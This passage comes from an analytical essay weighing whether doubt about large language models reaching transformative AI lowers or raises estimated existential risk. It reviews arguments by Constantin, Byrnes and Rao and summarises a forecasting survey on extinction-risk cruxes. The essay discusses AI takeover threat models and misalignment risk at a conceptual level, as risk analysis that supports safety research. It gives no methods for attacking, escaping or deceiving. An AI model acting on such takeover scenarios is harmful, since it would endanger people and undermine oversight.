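The third step needs both premises to be nearly certain. Someone who is 90% sure of the first premise, and 90% sure of the second if the first is true, still assigns 10% probability to LLMs and 9% to other paradigms. With the usual illustrative conditional risks of 10% for LLMs and 25% for other paradigms, total risk is 3.25%, which few people would call remote for an outcome this bad. If they were 99% sure each time, total risk would be about 0.35%. Evidence against LLMs can't provide this certainty, because it supports only the first premise. The 2025 survey question on whether scaling current approaches was likely to produce general intelligence also addressed only that premise, so the researchers who answered that it was unlikely weren't commenting on the second.

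Sarah Constantin, in *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*, also defends the second premise. She thinks an AI needs to be an agent to be dangerous in the way people fear, and that an agent has to understand cause and effect well enough to predict what its actions would do and keep the same goal when it revises its concepts. A chess engine trained on one way of writing down the game generally can't transfer its skill to another, and she thinks nobody knows how to build a machine whose goals would survive that sort of change. She therefore expects agentic AGI to be more than ten years away.

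In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes objects mainly to her title. He reports that she agrees that AGI is possible, that it would kill everyone by default, and that making it value human life is difficult, perhaps impossible. She disputes only that it will come soon and through scaling LLMs. One reader made the same complaint, saying that anyone who thought alignment was that hard should still be very worried, even if AGI was a long way off.

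This disagreement is about the time horizon. For example, someone who gives advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and puts the risk if it arrives at 90%, should put the total risk over those ten years at 9%. If they also give it a 60% chance of arriving by 2100, and the risk if it arrives stays the same, their total risk by then is at least 54%. They could reasonably be alarmed about the century while staying calm about the next decade.

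Constantin has a reason for hope beyond the next decade. She expects the necessary advance to come from a few unusual people who pursue a distant vision of true AGI for years with little reward, because most researchers get ahead by steadily improving deep networks. Such people tend to write about their ideas, so others could find them and persuade them not to push too hard. In the race model, a few such conversations could lower the hazard rate of the other paradigms.

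Byrnes similarly asks researchers not to publish ideas that would bring transformative AI closer, and asks their managers not to base pay and promotion on open publication. But he doubts this would delay it much. A reader of Constantin's essay expected investment to grow so much that, within 15 years, many of the world's best minds would be working on the missing pieces. That has been the better forecast so far, as David Silver's billion-dollar company shows. LLM agents can now complete some tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, which is evidence against the claim that nobody can build a machine that pursues a goal persistently. Constantin's point about changing concepts is harder to test, because an agent can finish a long task without having to rethink what its goal means.

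Byrnes disagrees in a different way with his other target, Venkatesh Rao's essay *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. By Byrnes's account, the 7,000-word essay concludes that a language model trained on internet text won't be a powerful agent, though an AI trained with a robot body could be. Byrnes replies that people will then build AIs with robot bodies, so we should discuss whether those would be dangerous. He doubts that a literal body is necessary, but thinks an AI probably needs some set of actions to choose from, such as opening a particular document. LLM agents can already choose among actions of this kind.

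Rao holds that an AI with the right kind of experience of a world would pose an ordinary engineering risk, comparable at worst to living with sharks or the virus that causes Covid. He also denies that adding computing power could make an AI as far beyond people as people are beyond viruses. These claims give the alternatives a low conditional risk in the sum, so Rao doesn't need the second premise. He and Byrnes disagree about danger, and moving the horizon would not settle that. The comparison with Covid is not very reassuring, however, because the virus killed millions of people without being able to plan.

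### The alarming argument

The alarming argument shares its first premise with the reassuring one, and then adds three more:

- **Something else will become transformative AI.** This sends most of the lost credence to other paradigms and little to "none". It is false if the successor arrives after the horizon.
- **That something is more dangerous.** This makes the average conditional risk of the alternatives higher than that of LLMs. It could be false if the successor kept the human habits that LLMs learn from text, or if a design meant to be safer came first.
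- **The added danger outweighs the delay.** This keeps the share of credence that goes to "none" below the break-even share. It is false if too many arrivals move past the horizon, or if people use the extra years to make the later ones much safer.

If LLMs don't lead to advanced AI, it can be true both that nothing else will soon and that something else eventually will. In the race between paradigms, when LLMs become less likely to win, most of the lost probability goes to no paradigm winning if the period is ten years, but most of it goes to other paradigms if the period is a hundred. Someone could therefore accept the reassuring argument for the next decade and the alarming one for the next century.

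The claim about danger doesn't have to be certain, but doubt about it weakens the conclusion. Someone who thinks the alternatives are equally likely to carry a 25% risk or the same 10% as LLMs should use the average, 17.5%. The break-even share for "none" then falls from 60% to 43%.

In 2023, Byrnes argued for only part of this. His main claim was that people who doubt LLMs have no reason to be much more confident that transformative AI will go well. This claim is about the risk if transformative AI arrives, and it can be true even if total risk falls. He also wanted transformative AI to come later, because he thought people were far from ready for it but were making slow, steady progress. On his view, then, delay has some benefit, and the alternatives to LLMs have to be dangerous enough to outweigh it.

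He came closest to the full argument in an aside, where he wrote that he would feel "slightly less concerned" about existential risk if he believed that LLMs could become transformative AI with little more than extra scale. So the other possibilities seemed slightly worse to him than LLMs, even with their delays.

The word "slightly" makes sense for someone who thinks every paradigm is very dangerous. Suppose LLMs carry an 80% risk and the alternatives 90%. These are not Byrnes's figures, though he is also very pessimistic. The break-even share for "none" is then only 11%, and it would be 20% even if the alternatives were certain to end in catastrophe. So someone very pessimistic about LLMs should find doubt about them reassuring unless a replacement is almost sure to arrive by the horizon. With the hazard rates in the race example, 17% of the lost credence goes to "none" even over a hundred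 years. That is above the 11% break-even share, so this person's total risk falls.

Byrnes's remark is consistent with this if he was counting catastrophes at any date. He thinks transformative AI will obviously exist eventually, so with no time limit, doubt about one paradigm shifts probability only to other paradigms, and the effect on overall risk depends only on their relative danger. He was also less sure of a long wait than many sceptics. In 2023 he was confident that transformative AI would not arrive that year, and thought it probably would not arrive in 2024, but he considered 10 or 20 years more than enough time for researchers to invent a new technique and scale it up.

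In his 2026 note, he wrote that he still basically stands by the post. But the remark was about LLMs that needed little beyond scale. Developers have since added a lot of reinforcement learning, which he thinks makes LLMs more dangerous, so today's models may not compare as well with the alternatives.

Byrnes also asks people who are afraid of AI in general to be clearer that they don't mean only LLMs. He names Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, as someone who seems to have high credence in disaster but only medium credence that an LLM will cause it. Listeners who think the warning is only about LLMs will take each disappointing model as evidence against it.

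### When a new paradigm makes matters worse

Both arguments appeared in an online exchange in 2025. One participant had argued that LLMs would not scale to AGI. Another replied that this might be right but hardly changed the concern, because trillions of dollars and thousands of talented researchers might produce AGI by another method within a lifetime. The second participant added that the situation would be worse if the new method made today's most concrete safety techniques useless.

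On its own, the reply shows only that losing those techniques would make advanced AI more dangerous if it arrived by another route. Whether total risk would also rise depends on how much of the research carries over and how long the new method takes.

The same participant mentioned a danger that may not depend on the paradigm, because it comes more from what the AI can do than from how it learns. If AI can do most human work, whoever controls it might gain lasting power over everyone else, and governments would have less reason to respect citizens whose labour they no longer need. If this outcome counts as a catastrophe and is equally likely under every paradigm, the break-even share for that part of the risk is zero, so any delay past the horizon lowers that risk. A person might therefore correctly conclude that doubt about LLMs raises the risk of a takeover by AI and lowers the risk of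 a takeover by humans.

The sceptic replied that nobody can usefully prepare for a technology they can't describe. Robots that do most human work in 2050 might cost as much as a used car, run free software and obey their owners, in which case they need not concentrate power. Or a few companies might keep the robots for themselves, and we can't know now which will happen. The sceptic thought weak evidence might justify spending a little on the problem, but not a worldwide ban on AI research.

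This argument concerns the last step of the reassuring argument, and it gives no reason to think total risk is low. Someone who can't tell which of the two futures is coming should average the risks of both, and the average may be high. This argument does give a reason to wait before acting. The sceptic suggested that six months of study once robots make up 1% of the economy would be more useful than five years of study beforehand, just as people would learn more from a year of experiments with a new drug than from a century of thinking about it.

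Whether waiting is wise depends on how quickly the technology spreads. In the sceptic's example, robots take about ten years to go from 1% of the economy to 25%, which leaves plenty of time to study them. Byrnes expects a new paradigm to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in at most two years. If he is right, the most productive period for research might be too short to use, or might not come at all. So two people could agree that AGI is 25 years away and still disagree about whether to start work today.

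### What forecasters said when asked

Most of these arguments come from people who had already taken a side. Another way to compare them is to ask forecasters how particular events would change their estimates, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in a project from May 2022 to October 2023.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and with three superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term forecasts. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100. They then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change that probability a lot. One expert's event was that developers would train the leading AI systems by reinforcement learning on long tasks.

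The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers then chose a smaller set for a longer survey, in which the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven experts worried about AI also took the longer survey but answered only three or six questions each. For every question, people estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

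To rank the questions, the researchers used the value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate. Let U be extinction and c the event:

value of c = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

D measures how far a new probability q is from an old one p:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

An event that would greatly change the estimate scores low if it is very unlikely. The researchers then divided the score by its maximum, which is the score for learning for certain whether extinction will happen. The result is the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would remove.

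In the running example, learning whether LLMs come first would move the person's estimate of total risk from 11.75% to either 10% or 14.4%. The value of finding out is about 0.6% of the maximum, so even a definite answer would leave them almost as unsure about catastrophe as before.

The table shows three questions relevant to the two arguments. "Change in risk" is the average factor by which people multiplied their estimate of extinction risk when assuming the event happened.

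| Event | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: change in risk | Experts: chance | Experts: change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from deep learning at least doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030 | 33% | × 2.5 | 17% | × 1.2 |
| A machine matches human experts in a broad test before 2040 | 53% | × 1.0 | 60% | × 1.4 |
| No AI by 2070 is both highly able and reliably aligned | 34% | × 0.8 | 46% | × 1.5 |

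The revenue question is the one most closely related to the success of today's methods. Both groups thought fast revenue growth would make extinction more likely, so slower growth should make it less likely. The experts' average estimate of extinction was about 17%. Fast growth would raise it to about 20%, and by the law of total probability, the absence of fast growth would lower it to about 16%. These figures are rough because averages over a few people don't combine exactly. They support the reassuring conclusion, even with a horizon of 2100, but the effect is small.

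Revenue is also a poor proxy for which paradigm will produce transformative AI. Deep learning includes most reinforcement-learning agents as well as LLMs. LLMs could earn a lot of money without ever becoming transformative, and some of that money might fund research into their successor. Revenue growth could also slow because competition cut prices, so a slowdown would be weak evidence about what LLMs can do.

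The answers were unstable too. In the one-minute round, every superforecaster's answers gave the revenue question a value of exactly zero. Two months later, the question had the second-highest average value of those about 2030, at 1.68% of the maximum. Across all the questions about 2030, the values in the two rounds were almost uncorrelated (0.03).

One of the 75 questions, whether deep learning would hit a wall, was more relevant, but the researchers left it out of the longer survey. The answers might have been hard to interpret anyway, because the question counted several different events as a wall. For example, experts and forecasters might agree that deep learning was no longer promising, or they might expect advanced AI at least 20 years later than they did in 2023. The first could move credence to rival paradigms, while the second would move it to later dates.

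For comparison, the superforecasters also rated some popular questions from forecasting websites. One asked whether the first human-level machine would be an emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain. It was the only question in the ratings about which route would come first, and its value of information was 0.23% of the maximum. The superforecasters may have thought that emulation was very unlikely to come first, or that it would be about as dangerous as the other routes. The value of information is the same whether an event raises or lowers risk, so we can't tell from the score which way their risk estimates would have moved.

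The question about aligned AI shows how one event can support both arguments. The superforecasters thought extinction slightly less likely if no capable, aligned AI exists by 2070, while the experts thought it 50% more likely. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. The experts may have been thinking of powerful AI that nobody could align. If so, the superforecasters were moving credence to "none", while the experts were raising the conditional risk.

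The two groups disagreed much more about danger than about dates. They gave similar chances, 53% and 60%, that a machine would match human experts before 2040, but the superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 0.25% on average and the experts put it at 16.8%, about 67 times as high. They may have disagreed more about when transformative AI would come, since changing the world is harder than passing a test, but a difference in dates alone could hardly explain a gap that large. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk didn't change if the machine came before 2040, which makes sense if they thought it would be nearly harmless whenever it came.

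These results can't show what experts in general believe. The researchers found their experts through recommendations, and the survey compared a group already worried about AI with a group already sceptical of the danger. Only four to six experts answered each question, and after correction for multiple comparisons no question was significantly more informative than another. The quick filter may also have removed the questions that mattered most to the experts. Colleagues who knew the experts' views stood in for them at that stage, and were poor substitutes. A question the researchers picked at random from the bottom half came second among the experts' questions about 2030.

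Small changes of wording may also matter. The experts thought extinction would be nearly twice as likely if AI systems shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or other parts of ordinary life by 2030. A reader asked why such a warning wouldn't frighten people into taking precautions. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that many of the same experts had considered warnings involving mass deaths or great damage in a related project, and there the worried group's estimate fell.

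The forecasts are also old. The main survey took place in July 2023, before LLMs could work for hours on their own or contribute to AI research. By early 2024, two of the superforecasters had roughly quadrupled their estimates of the probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Events since then may have led many others to change their estimates.

The institute has put the revenue question on two public forecasting sites, Manifold and Metaculus, where it can collect newer answers. More answers would make the averages steadier, but they would still be about revenue. A better survey would ask each person how likely LLMs, reinforcement-learning agents and paradigms not yet described are to be the first route to advanced AI by 2050 and by 2100, and how likely catastrophe is in each case. It would also need to ask how those answers would change if LLMs never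 became good enough, because we can't tell from the chances of coming first how soon a rival would arrive without LLMs.
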